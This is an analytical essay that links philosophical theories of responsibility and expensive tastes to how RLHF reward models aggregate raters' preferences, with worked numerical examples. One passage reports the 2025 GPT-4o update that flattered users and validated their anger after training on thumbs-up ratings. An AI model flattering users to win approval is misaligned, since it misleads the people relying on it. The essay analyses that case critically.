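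Roemer replies that his proposal is political and not metaphysical. Each society applies the rule using its own view of what people control, and he expects the United States to choose a shorter list of circumstances than Sweden. Societies can therefore use the rule while philosophers still disagree about free will, but the rule can't correct a society's mistakes about responsibility. If most voters wrongly believe that poor people smoke because they are weak-willed, they will leave poverty off the list.

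In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, a later restatement, Roemer complains that philosophers who invent cases with a missing circumstance hold social science to an ideal standard, when policymakers only want to get things approximately right. Five circumstances with two or four levels each can produce 128 types, or about 8,000 people per type in a population of a million. Swedish records allow more than a thousand types. When researchers lack data on a circumstance, they wrongly attribute its effects to effort, so they underestimate how much inequality is due to circumstances. Knowing that the error usually runs in this direction is useful, but we know it only if everything on the list of circumstances belongs there, and Dworkin and Cohen disagree about whether a taste does.

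Differences within a type also needn't reflect choices. In the lecture slides *Responsibility and causality*, Schokkaert objects that in applied work they may simply reflect different preferences. One steelworker may have smoked for 5 years and another for 40 because the first never much liked tobacco. Neither chose how tobacco tastes to him, but Roemer's rule attributes the difference to effort unless a listed circumstance predicts it. Roemer wants to excuse people for preferences that their circumstances gave them, but in practice his rule holds them responsible for unchosen preferences that the listed circumstances don't explain.

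Suppose officials wanted to equalise opportunities for musical enjoyment. If they counted what parents played at home as a circumstance, they would compare the Berg lover only with other people brought up on Berg. If she were typical of that group, she would have a claim to as much enjoyment as a typical person from any other home. If they counted only income, sex and region, they would treat her as having made poor use of her opportunities.

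Roemer has a further reason to excuse the Berg lover. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, he proposes an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, and treats everything a person did or experienced before it as a circumstance. She acquired her taste at six, so it counts as a circumstance, but buying a season ticket at thirty counts as effort. Roemer accepts that this would have radical implications for redistribution among adults. He would rather have governments spend more on young children than lower the age.

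Roemer disagrees with Dworkin about endorsed preferences. In the Boston Review essay, he imagines a child who grows up in a poor home without books, comes to think education worthless, and regards this attitude as part of who he is. As an adult he earns little. Roemer thinks Dworkin would have to deny him compensation, whereas Roemer would give it because the attitude came from circumstances the child couldn't control. Dworkin could answer that an endorsement doesn't count if the convictions behind it formed in the wrong way, or that the child never had a fair share of resources. The second answer is better because it doesn't require anyone to examine the child's convictions. But if the child had received a fair share and still earned little because he didn't care for school, Roemer and Dworkin would still disagree.

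Roemer also thinks officials could apply his rule without the intrusive questions that Anderson objected to. Suppose rich and poor people both get cancer but only poor people get tuberculosis. Researchers could collect private information from a small random sample of patients and work out how spending on each disease would affect the life expectancy of each type. The health ministry could then spend more on tuberculosis and give everyone with the same disease at the same stage the same treatment. No doctor would have to ask a patient about his income or diet. This largely meets the complaint about privacy, but hospitals would treat the professor who smoked for 30 years the same way as the steelworker. Roemer accepts such losses to protect patients' trust in their doctors.

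### Two principles and one sum

The economist Marc Fleurbaey asked which principles a fair system of transfers should satisfy. His compensation principle requires people who are alike in everything they are responsible for to end up equally well off. His principle of liberal reward requires people in the same circumstances to receive the same transfer, where a tax is a negative transfer. Liberal reward rests on the idea that any remaining differences between such people are their own affair, so the government shouldn't favour one of them. Dworkin's auction follows liberal reward by giving every castaway 100 shells, whatever they want to buy.

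Both principles are attractive, but they can conflict. Suppose people do paid tasks. Let *y* be how much someone earns per task, which depends on talent and counts as a circumstance. Let *z* be how many tasks she takes on, which depends on how she weighs money against free time and is something she answers for. Then

outcome = transfer + *y·z*.

Suppose each of *y* and *z* is either 1 or 3. Among people who do one task, the less talented earn 1 and the more talented earn 3, so compensation requires the less talented person's transfer to be 2 higher. Among people who do three tasks, the less talented earn 3 and the more talented earn 9, so the less talented person's transfer must be 6 higher.

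Liberal reward requires everyone with the same talent to receive the same transfer, however many tasks they do. The difference between the transfers to the less talented and the more talented must then be the same for people who do one task as for people who do three. It can't be both 2 and 6, so no system of transfers satisfies both principles. *Separable Utility and Taste-Independence* (2021) traces proofs of such incompatibilities to papers that Fleurbaey published in 1994 and 1995.

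The conflict arises because talent multiplies the effect of work. If the outcome were transfer + *y* + *z*, a less talented person would always be 2 behind a more talented one who did the same number of tasks, and an extra transfer of 2 would satisfy both principles. *Equality of opportunity and the intergenerational transmission of lifestyles* (Silva-Illanes and Tsuchiya, 2025) uses the term "interaction effect" for cases where circumstances change how much a person's effort achieves. Such cases are common. For instance, an hour of homework probably helps a child with a good teacher more than a child with a bad one.

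### What each compromise gives up

Two compromise rules each satisfy one principle fully and the other partly. Fleurbaey (1995), in *3 Solutions for the Compensation Problem*, characterises both rules and shows that their properties mirror each other.

Under conditional equality, officials choose a reference value for what people are held responsible for, then set transfers that would make everyone equally well off if they all had that value. Under egalitarian equivalence, officials choose a reference circumstance instead. They then make each person as well off as she would be, with her own preferences, if everyone had that circumstance and received the same transfer. Schokkaert explains that when officials can't achieve exact equality, they should, under either rule, give priority to whoever is worst off by that rule's measure.

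Suppose there are four people, one for each combination of *y* and *z*. They earn a total of 16, which officials can only redistribute. In the table, conditional equality uses one task as the reference value, and egalitarian equivalence uses the lower talent as the reference circumstance.

| Person | Earnings | Transfer under conditional equality | Final outcome | Transfer under egalitarian equivalence | Final outcome |
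|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less talented, one task | 1 | +1 | 2 | +2 | 3 |
| More talented, one task | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Less talented, three tasks | 3 | +1 | 4 | +2 | 5 |
| More talented, three tasks | 9 | −1 | 8 | −4 | 5 |

Conditional equality satisfies liberal reward, since both less talented people receive 1 and both more talented people pay 1. But it satisfies compensation only for people who do one task. The two people who do three tasks end up with 4 and 8, even though they work equally hard.

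Under egalitarian equivalence, people who do the same number of tasks always end up equal, as compensation requires. But one of the two more talented people pays nothing and the other pays 4, although they differ only in how much they like working. The hard-working one could fairly complain that the government is taxing her attitude to leisure.

The results also depend heavily on the reference values. If officials use three tasks as the reference for conditional equality, each less talented person receives 3 and each more talented person pays 3. Both people who do three tasks then end up with 6, but among those who do one task, the less talented person ends up with 4 and the more talented person with nothing. If officials use the higher talent as the reference for egalitarian equivalence, people who do one task get 1 and people who do three get 7, instead of 3 and 5. Neither rule determines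 which reference to use, so officials would have to decide on other grounds how much income people should lose for preferring leisure.

Roemer's rule fully satisfies compensation in this example but doesn't determine how much better off hard workers should be. Outcomes of 3 and 5, 1 and 7, or 4 and 4 all get the same score because their average is 4. This fits Roemer's description of his view as egalitarian about differences due to circumstances and utilitarian about differences due to effort. He could object that if everyone got 4, people would do fewer tasks and there would be less to share. That is a good practical reason, but it relies on incentives rather than on the idea that people should bear the consequences of what they are responsible for.

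It may be possible to combine the two approaches. Trannoy (2017), in *Les théories de l'égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer*, proposes a weaker principle of "reward on average" compatible with compensation. Fleurbaey and Peragine, in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity*, argue that the conflict between compensation and reward is part of a broader conflict between judging opportunities before people act and comparing people afterwards.

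A scenario from Silva-Illanes and Tsuchiya illustrates the broader conflict. There are 150 young adults whose parents smoked and 150 whose parents didn't. In each group, 50 would smoke whatever their parents did, 50 would never smoke, and 50 smoke only if their parents did. Smokers live to 75 on average and non-smokers to 85. A programme that gives two extra years to every child of smoking parents would narrow the gap between the two groups' average lifespans, making their opportunities more equal. But among the people who would smoke in any case, those with smoking parents would now live to 77 on average and those with non-smoking parents to 75, although their parents' habits didn't affect whether they smoked.

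The people harmed by their parents' smoking are the 50 who would otherwise not have started. A programme could give each of them six years instead, but officials can't tell them apart from the other 50 smokers whose parents smoked.

### Fleurbaey's case for holding people to their preferences

The two principles don't determine which traits are circumstances. Cohen's original view would count every unchosen expensive taste as a circumstance, whereas Dworkin counts only the tastes people disown. Like Dworkin, Fleurbaey holds people responsible for the preferences they endorse, but for a different reason. Schokkaert summarises Fleurbaey's position, mostly from the book *Fairness, Responsibility, and Welfare* (2008).

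Fleurbaey doubts that we can use control to separate what people are responsible for from what they should be compensated for. In a standard economic model, a person has certain preferences and certain options, and her decision follows mechanically from the two. If she buys less wine when the price rises, the price change has caused her to do so, and it is hard to call her reaction a free choice. He thinks it makes more sense to hold her responsible for the disposition that governs how she reacts. But people don't normally choose their dispositions either. Cohen would conclude that she may be owed compensation for hers, while Fleurbaey concludes that control is the wrong test of responsibility.

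Fleurbaey also thinks Dworkin's test can be very harsh to some badly off people, since someone can endorse a preference and still regret the disadvantages that come with it. Cohen made the same objection on behalf of the Berg lover. On Fleurbaey's view, being responsible for something doesn't justify a disadvantage. People assume responsibility when they accept liabilities, and independent principles of fairness determine which liabilities they can be asked to accept. He values people's freedom to make their own choices. On this approach, we can tell the Berg lover that she has a fair share of money and that what she does with it is up to her. We needn't tell her that her taste is her fault, or that she can't sensibly call it bad luck.

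This explanation is kinder than Dworkin's, but it relies entirely on the claim that her share is fair. She says it isn't, because the same wage buys her far less of what she loves than it buys her neighbour. Liberal reward would rule out giving her more if people are responsible for their tastes and she and her neighbour are otherwise in the same circumstances. Cohen would reply that the price of what she loves is one of her circumstances. Liberal reward can't settle this disagreement, because it applies only after we have decided what counts as a circumstance.

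Fleurbaey also applies his view to gambling. *Egalitarianism, option luck* defends the principle that nobody should ever be held responsible for their luck, even after taking a risk. The essay still supports some of the policies that Dworkin bases on option luck, but derives them from liberal reward. For example, two people with the same initial opportunities but different levels of caution could receive the same transfers, because the government has no reason to favour the cautious one.

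Respecting people's preferences is different from making them equally satisfied. Schokkaert compares an average graduate in Iceland, who has a life expectancy of 81.5 years and an income of $36,510, with an average person in Sierra Leone who never went to school and has a life expectancy of 41.8 years and an income of $806. The second person may be happier because she expects less. But if both would rather have the Icelander's life, a measure that respects their preferences will count the person in Sierra Leone as worse off. Such a measure avoids treating people as well off because they are content with very little, at least when hardship has lowered their expectations without changing what they would prefer.

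One such measure is equivalent income. Suppose a man with a bad back earns £20,000 and would be just as willing to live on £15,000 in good health. His equivalent income is £15,000. The measure depends on how much he thinks health matters, not on how happy he is. The Berg lover and her neighbour earn the same and face the same prices. If they are also equally healthy, they are equally well off on this measure, no matter how much more he enjoys his evenings.

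The origins of preferences still matter a little on this view, because Schokkaert thinks we should respect only "authentic" preferences. He cites estimates that a ban on fast-food advertising would reduce the number of overweight children aged 3 to 11 by 10 per cent and of overweight adolescents by 12 per cent. If advertising can create a taste for burgers, we may doubt that a child should be held responsible for having it. Applying the rule would require an account of which influences on preferences are acceptable, which Christman, Fischer and Ravizza all found hard to provide.

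### What people think about unchosen influences

If each society draws up its own list of circumstances, it matters whether ordinary people excuse each other for preferences they didn't choose. Erik Schokkaert and Kurt Devooght asked students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia about this in *Responsibility-sensitive fair compensation in different cultures* (2003). According to Silva-Illanes and Tsuchiya, respondents read about four imaginary people and chose how to divide a public healthcare budget or redistribute income among them. In one version, one person works hard because she grew up in a hard-working family, and another prefers leisure because her family cared less about work. Some respondents favoured the people who are already better off because of how they behave, which Schokkaert and Devooght called "countercompensation".

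A later study by Le Clainche and Wittwer in four European countries used treatment for anaemia as its example. The imaginary patients did or didn't eat red meat because of how their parents had raised them. In both studies, upbringing completely determines behaviour. Silva-Illanes and Tsuchiya consider this unrealistic, because it leaves people responsible for nothing if we consider the influence of upbringing unfair. But such cases are useful for comparing Dworkin with Cohen. The woman who prefers leisure didn't choose her preference, so anyone who makes her bear its consequences must think either that responsibility doesn't require choice or that she could still have acted differently.

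In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Alexander Cappelen and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with real money. They randomly assigned each of a group of Norwegian students a rate of return, and the students chose how much to invest. The researchers then paired them up, and each student proposed how to divide the pair's total. Suppose one student invests 100 kroner and doubles it, while the other invests 200 and quadruples it, making 1,000 in total. Someone who wants strict equality will give each of them 500. Someone who holds people responsible for their investment but not their rate of return will give them about 333 and 667. Someone who thinks people should keep what they make will give them 200 and 800. The researchers estimated that roughly four in ten students favoured strict equality, slightly fewer favoured dividing the money in proportion to investment, and fewer than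 one in five thought people should keep what they had made.

Many of these students therefore distinguished what others had chosen from what had happened to them. But the experiment didn't test why someone had invested little. A student whose parents had taught him to be careful with money would look the same as one who couldn't be bothered.

In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Peter Andre (2025) tested whether people make allowances for such influences. American participants judged how much money workers deserved for their effort, and some of the workers had faced circumstances that discouraged hard work. Participants rewarded these workers the same as others who had made the same effort. Some thought this was fair in principle. Others understood that circumstances affect effort but made no adjustment, because they couldn't know how hard a particular worker would have tried in better circumstances.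 Roemer's percentiles are a way of making that adjustment, so many people apparently don't reason as he recommends.

Silva-Illanes and Tsuchiya surveyed 425 adults in Chile online about smokers whose parents had smoked. Fifty-seven per cent thought parents' habits had a moderate or strong influence on whether people smoke, but only 15 per cent agreed that smokers with smoking parents were less responsible for smoking. Seventy-nine per cent said adults were responsible regardless of what their parents did. Many respondents therefore thought that parents influence whether their children smoke, but not that this makes the children less responsible.

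Respondents then compared programmes that would each add 300 years of life in total to a population of 300. Of the 333 people with a clear favourite, 56 per cent wanted to give every group the same, 22 per cent favoured non-smokers, 15 per cent favoured smokers, and 6 per cent favoured the children of smoking parents. Only the last two groups, about a fifth of the total, preferred a programme that would reduce the inequality caused by parents' smoking. Respondents who thought smokers with smoking parents were less responsible were more likely to favour smokers over an equal division.

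These figures are weak evidence about endorsed preferences. The respondents were mostly young men from an online panel, and an equal division may appeal to people who find the question difficult. The survey also asked whether smokers were responsible for their *decision*, and someone could say yes while still thinking others should help pay for the consequences. And many smokers wish they could stop. By Dworkin's test, their desire to smoke is a craving, and they should get more sympathy than the Berg lover.

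Perhaps respondents simply disapproved of smoking. Schokkaert describes a 1999 study by Peter Ubel and colleagues, who asked 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia to divide 100 hearts among 200 patients waiting for a transplant. Half the patients had an unhealthy lifestyle. In two versions of the question, the researchers stated that this lifestyle had not caused the heart disease, but this didn't change the answers. A juror who gave fewer hearts to the patients with unhealthy habits in those versions can't have done so because they brought the disease on themselves.

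This is a problem for letting each society draw up its own list of circumstances. People who dislike smoking may refuse to count parental smoking as a circumstance, although they would excuse an equally unchosen habit that they admired or found harmless. Roemer's rule would then deny some smokers help because their neighbours disapprove of them, even if the neighbours sincerely give responsibility as their reason.

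## How reward signals turn stated preferences into weights

Roemer's officials would know each patient's age, occupation and other listed circumstances, but developers who train an AI system on people's preferences often know only which of two outputs somebody picked. When they turn those choices into a training signal, they also determine whose preferences count for more, though they may not intend to.

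### From comparisons to scores

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. Developers then adjust how they behave, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of RLHF.

The model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a person, called a rater or annotator, picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, which gives each output a score *r*. They look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, assuming that a rater prefers output *a* to output *b* with probability

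1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two outputs with equal scores are each preferred half the time. An output that scores 1 point higher than another is preferred about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher about 88 per cent. The reward model is a neural network, so it can score outputs that nobody has compared.

Finally, the developers train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, needs no separate reward model but uses the same formula and pools people's choices in the same way.

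The scores are not amounts of welfare. The predicted choices depend only on the differences between outputs' scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the choices unchanged.

### What the record leaves out

A typical entry in the data contains a prompt, the output the rater picked and the output she rejected. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything else that affects the choice "hidden context". This includes who the rater is, what she earns and how she understood the instructions.

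Suppose three people ask a chatbot to plan an evening, and each prefers a plan with an opera to one with a film. The first grew up with opera and loves it. The second trained himself to love it at thirty-five, knowing what it would cost. The third never chose the taste and would like to be rid of it because it uses up his savings. Dworkin would give only the third a claim to help with the cost, while Cohen in 1989 would have given one to both the first and the third. But all three preferences produce the same record, so a reward model trained on it can't make either philosopher's distinction.

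The record doesn't show whether hardship shaped a preference either. A widow who has learned not to complain may pick the answer that tells her to put up with her symptoms, and the reward model will then score such advice more highly. The record also doesn't show how satisfying a preference harms other people. A rater choosing between two draft letters to a neighbour can prefer the more aggressive one without considering how the neighbour would feel.

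Whether people endorse what they pick has already mattered in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Someone can enjoy a compliment enough to press thumbs-up and still wish the chatbot wouldn't flatter her. In Frankfurt's terms, her rating records a first-order desire but not her second-order desires about what to want.

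OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should reduce flattery, since people may tire of it. But long-term satisfaction isn't endorsement, and Nussbaum's villagers show that people can be satisfied for years with far too little.

A single choice also gives little information about how much the rater cares. *MixDPO* (2026) proposes a way to model the strength of preferences and points out that even methods designed for people who disagree generally assume everyone's preferences are equally strong. Halpern and colleagues mention research that uses a rater's response time as a clue to strength.

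### One score for two groups

Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer output A to output B and pick A in 90 per cent of their comparisons. The other 20 per cent prefer B and pick B in 90 per cent of theirs. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, A wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

or 74 per cent of the pooled total. The lead that fits this rate is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. A reward model fitted to the majority alone would put A ahead by about 2.20, and one fitted to the minority alone would put B ahead by the same amount. The shared model puts A ahead by 1.05 for everyone, including people who pick B nine times out of ten.

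Each comparison counts once, so a group's weight is its share of the comparisons. The minority can count for less without anyone deciding that it should. If each member of the minority made four times as many comparisons as each member of the majority, A and B would tie. People with more time to rate outputs therefore have more influence, whatever they have at stake.

Some developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. With five randomly chosen raters per pair, A would win about 89 per cent of the time, and its lead would nearly double to 2.05.

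The last stage of training can widen the gap. In an idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(β × 1.05), where β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. If the model was equally likely to produce either at first, then with β = 1 it produces A 74 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' choices. With β = 5 the figure is more than 99 per cent, so people who prefer B hardly ever get it.

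In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of pooling preferences from different groups. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews using comparisons from two artificial groups. The larger group, which supplied 80 per cent of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the other preferred short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. In a second experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters with conflicting preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67 per cent accuracy and the other's with 70 per cent. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than chance. Because the raters in both experiments were artificial, the results show what pooling can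 do but not how often it happens to real users.

With more than two outputs, pooling can also favour something that few people want very much. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model with enough data and flexibility ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons each one wins against the others. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the example of three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

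| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but they come first if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, because they then win 50.3 per cent of comparisons against each alternative. The result can also depend on which comparisons developers choose. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups disagree about which of two answers is better. A third answer makes up 2 per cent of the sample, and raising its share to 4 per cent changes which answer comes first.

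### Averaging or raising the worst-off group

Returning to outputs A and B, suppose someone could tell us how much welfare each group would get from them.

| | Everyone gets A | Everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (80 per cent) | 10 | 4 |
| Minority (20 per cent) | 2 | 6 |
| Weighted average | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Worst-off group | 2 | 4 |

A developer who wants the highest average welfare will choose A. A developer who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible will choose B, even though under B four-fifths of users lose 6 units each so that the rest can gain 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates this choice to an older dispute between averaging, which the economist John Harsanyi defended, and protecting minorities, for which it cites Rawls.

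Averaging welfare and pooling comparisons both favour A here, but they can disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme that helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that including this information lowers each well-off student's welfare by 1 unit through boredom and raises each poor student's by 20, and that 80 per cent of the students are well off. Including it raises average welfare by 3.2. But the well-off majority prefers answers without it, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. A developer who averaged welfare would include it because the poor students have so much at stake, even without any special concern for the poor. But averaging also gives weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and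 colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

MaxMin-RLHF is designed to help the worst-off group of raters. It groups raters by their pattern of choices, fits a reward model to each group, and repeatedly trains the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. A model trained with a single reward model, on data with a ten-to-one majority, won 56 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. The MaxMin-RLHF model won 58 and 56 per cent. The majority did no worse under MaxMin-RLHF in this test, though it would have to in the case of A and B.

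A developer can also choose something in between. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula from welfare economics that adds up *uᵖ*/*p* across people, where *u* is how well a person does and *p* is a number the developer sets. When *p* is 1, the formula ranks outcomes by the average. Lower values give more weight to people who are doing badly, and at very low values the ranking in effect depends only on the worst-off person. With the welfare figures for A and B, the formula still favours A at *p* = −1 and only just favours B at *p* = −2. The developer can't derive *p* from the mathematics, because the choice depends on whether low satisfaction deserves extra weight.

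### Comparisons do not supply the welfare numbers

The welfare figures for A and B are assumptions. Nobody could have worked them out from the raters' choices, because both groups pick their favourite 90 per cent of the time, even though the majority has 6 units at stake and the minority has 4.

Changing the minority's scale can reverse the result. If its figures were 20 and 60 instead of 2 and 6, its members would still prefer B, but B would have the higher weighted average, 15.2 against 12. Changing only the starting point can matter too. Adding 5 to both of the minority's original figures makes them 7 and 11. A's lead in the weighted average stays at 4, but the worst-off group gets 7 under A and 4 under B, so a developer who wants to help the worst-off would switch from B to A.

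Shirali and colleagues study rules that combine different groups' scores into one ranking. They prove that, under weak conditions, such a rule must be some form of weighted average if the ranking has to be the same for every set of scores that fits the comparisons. This excludes any rule that maximizes the worst-off group's score, because comparisons show only what each person prefers, not who is worst off. MaxMin-RLHF can compare groups only by treating their separately learned scores as if they shared a scale and a starting point.

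Even a developer who only wants the average can't calculate it from pooled comparisons. Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that the scores in it really are units of welfare. All three of these populations would still pick A 74 per cent of the time:

| Population | A's average lead |
|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 80 per cent prefer A by 2.20, and 20 per cent prefer B by 2.20 | 1.32 |
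| 80 per cent prefer A by 2.51, and 20 per cent prefer B by 20 | −1.99 |

In the last population B is better on average, but the pooled data look the same as in the other two.

Recording which rater made each choice would help. Suppose each rater compares A and B twice. If everyone has the same 74 per cent chance of picking A each time, about 38 per cent of raters will give two different answers. If the population is made up of the 80 and 20 per cent groups described earlier, only 18 per cent will. Two answers per person can therefore reveal a split that one answer each would hide. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, after which developers could pursue any welfare aim. Developers would still need to assume something about how one person's scores compare with another's. *Open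 Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that they often don't have labels for raters or their types.

Some newer methods do not use a single score. Nash learning from human feedback seeks the model whose outputs do best in head-to-head comparisons against any rival model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, when developers have only comparisons, this method has the best possible guarantee against falling far short of the highest average welfare. But A beats B in 74 per cent of comparisons, so without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the method would always produce A. The paper also states that high average welfare is necessary but not sufficient when a population is varied.

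### Separate models still share data

If a chatbot could tell the groups apart, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority. Their welfare would then be 10 and 6, with an average of 9.2. This is better on either aim than giving everyone the same output, so many recent methods try to learn what each user wants.

Personalisation can't remove every conflict. A family going on holiday together needs a shared plan, and a neighbour still has to read the aggressive letter. Shirali and colleagues add that a single model may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues report concerns that personalised systems may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

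Personalised models also draw on shared data. Few users provide enough comparisons to train their own reward model, and storing one per user would be expensive, so most methods learn a few patterns from everybody's data and describe each user as a mixture of them. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new people. In one of its tests, the model learned from users with 100 or 150 comparisons each, then adapted to newcomers with 50 each. This approach probably works best for newcomers who resemble the people in the original data. Someone who wants something unusual may not fit any mixture well, and would then have an expensive taste in the sense that she must supply more comparisons to get equally good answers.

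Ding and colleagues consider how to allocate human preference data in the case where developers can afford human answers for only some comparisons and use an AI system's guesses for the rest. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues prove that spending the budget to maximise average accuracy can leave a group badly served even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum needs. Their method selects next the human answer expected to do the most good, giving more weight to improvements for people who are poorly represented or belong to a group the developer has chosen to favour.

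In their main test they gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the simulated users and set *p* at −5, which strongly favours people whose preferences the data represent badly. The method obtained true answers for only a fifth of the comparisons, yet on average the resulting models closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in predicting preferences between models trained only on guesses and models trained only on true answers. But *u* here measures how accurately the data represent a person's preferences, not how well her life goes, so the method helps people whose preferences are badly represented, whether or not they are badly off.

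Current reward models are not very good at judging what individuals want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that leading general-purpose models fall well short and that larger ones aren't reliably better. In one model family, a 20-billion-parameter version did worse than a 7-billion-parameter one in all three subject areas. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to rate personalised answers, and their scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at about 0.3. But trained human raters agreed with one another only moderately, so part of the problem may be that it is hard for anyone to judge what suits someone else.

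### Whose preferences a developer uses

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement, argues that anyone who claims to respect diverse preferences must say whose preferences define success. OpenAI has given part of an answer. It trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and it said in its account of the flattery episode that the relative weighting of these signals shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI's staff therefore decide how much users' stated preferences count relative to the other signals, before the question of how to weigh one user against another arises.

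OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that employees propose and approve the text, and that public feedback is one source of changes. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users can override, for instance by asking for a different tone.

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), they agreed about 80 per cent of the time with an AI system that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent average could mean that everyone disagrees with the Model Spec a fifth of the time or, much more worryingly, that a fifth of people disagree with nearly all of it.

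When OpenAI used the results to revise the document, it focused on preferences that participants shared. It acknowledged that participants had judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that on some questions no single default would satisfy everyone. People whose preferences differ from the default have to know that they can ask for something else, and then take the trouble to ask.

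## Whether a reward signal should treat preferences as chosen or as grounds for compensation

A user who wants a chatbot to write formally can often ask it to, and nobody else loses anything. Developers then have no reason to care whether she chose this preference or would give it up. Those questions matter when satisfying her uses up something others also want. This happens when everyone has to share one output, or when developers would have to spend more of a limited budget for human ratings and computing on her.

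Suppose a council can afford only one chatbot to advise residents on housing, benefits and health, and it must answer everyone in the same style. Four-fifths of residents want brisk, blunt answers. The rest want slow, gentle ones with plenty of reassurance. Let the blunt style be output A from the earlier welfare example and the gentle style output B. Under A, each majority resident gets 10 units of welfare and each minority resident gets 2. Under B, they get 4 and 6 respectively.

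The council could compensate the minority by giving its members extra weight in the average, but B would average higher than A only if each of them counted more than six times as much as a member of the majority. It could instead guarantee everyone a minimum, say 3 units. The chatbot would then have to be gentle a quarter of the time, giving the minority an average of 3 and the majority 8.5. Or the council could pay for a second, gentle chatbot. If the cost lowered everyone's welfare by 1 unit, the majority would get 9 and the minority 5. The majority would give something up under any of these options and could fairly ask why.

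### Five histories of one preference

Residents may have come to want gentle answers in several ways. Some deliberately cultivated the preference when they decided to live by an ideal of slow, courteous conversation, knowing that ordinary services would then grate on them. Others grew up in homes where people spoke gently, and they are glad of it. Some grew up in similar homes but wish that a blunt remark didn't upset them for the rest of the day. Others learned to prefer soothing, undemanding answers because their employers punished them for asking questions. The rest had no strong preference until they spent a year with an earlier chatbot that flattered and reassured everybody.

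Researchers who study reward signals don't seem to have argued directly about whether such histories should affect how much a preference counts. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from what Dworkin, Cohen and Roemer wrote about money, welfare and opportunity. "Claim" means a claim to an unspecified amount of compensation.

| Why residents want gentle answers | Dworkin | Cohen in 1989 | Cohen in 2004 | Roemer |
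|---|---|---|---|---|
| They cultivated the preference, knowing the cost | No claim | No claim | Claim, if they thought gentleness valuable | No claim, unless listed circumstances explain why they did so |
| They inherited it and endorse it | No claim | Claim | Claim | Claim, if upbringing is on the list |
| They inherited it and regret it | Claim | Claim | Claim | Claim, if upbringing is on the list |
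| They adapted to hardship and now endorse it | Claim to a fair share of resources, but probably not to gentle answers | Claim | Claim | Claim, if the hardship is on the list |
| An earlier chatbot produced it and they now endorse it | No claim, unless the chatbot shaped them improperly | Claim, unless they knew the risk | Claim, unless they knew the risk and saw nothing valuable in gentleness | Claim, if exposure to that chatbot is on the list |

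Residents who inherited the preference and endorse it are in the same position as the Berg lover, and Dworkin and Cohen disagree about them for the same reasons. Those who regret it have a claim to compensation on every view, at least if Roemer's list includes upbringing, but it may not be a claim to gentle answers. If a short course would teach them to take blunt advice calmly, Cohen would have others pay for the course instead.

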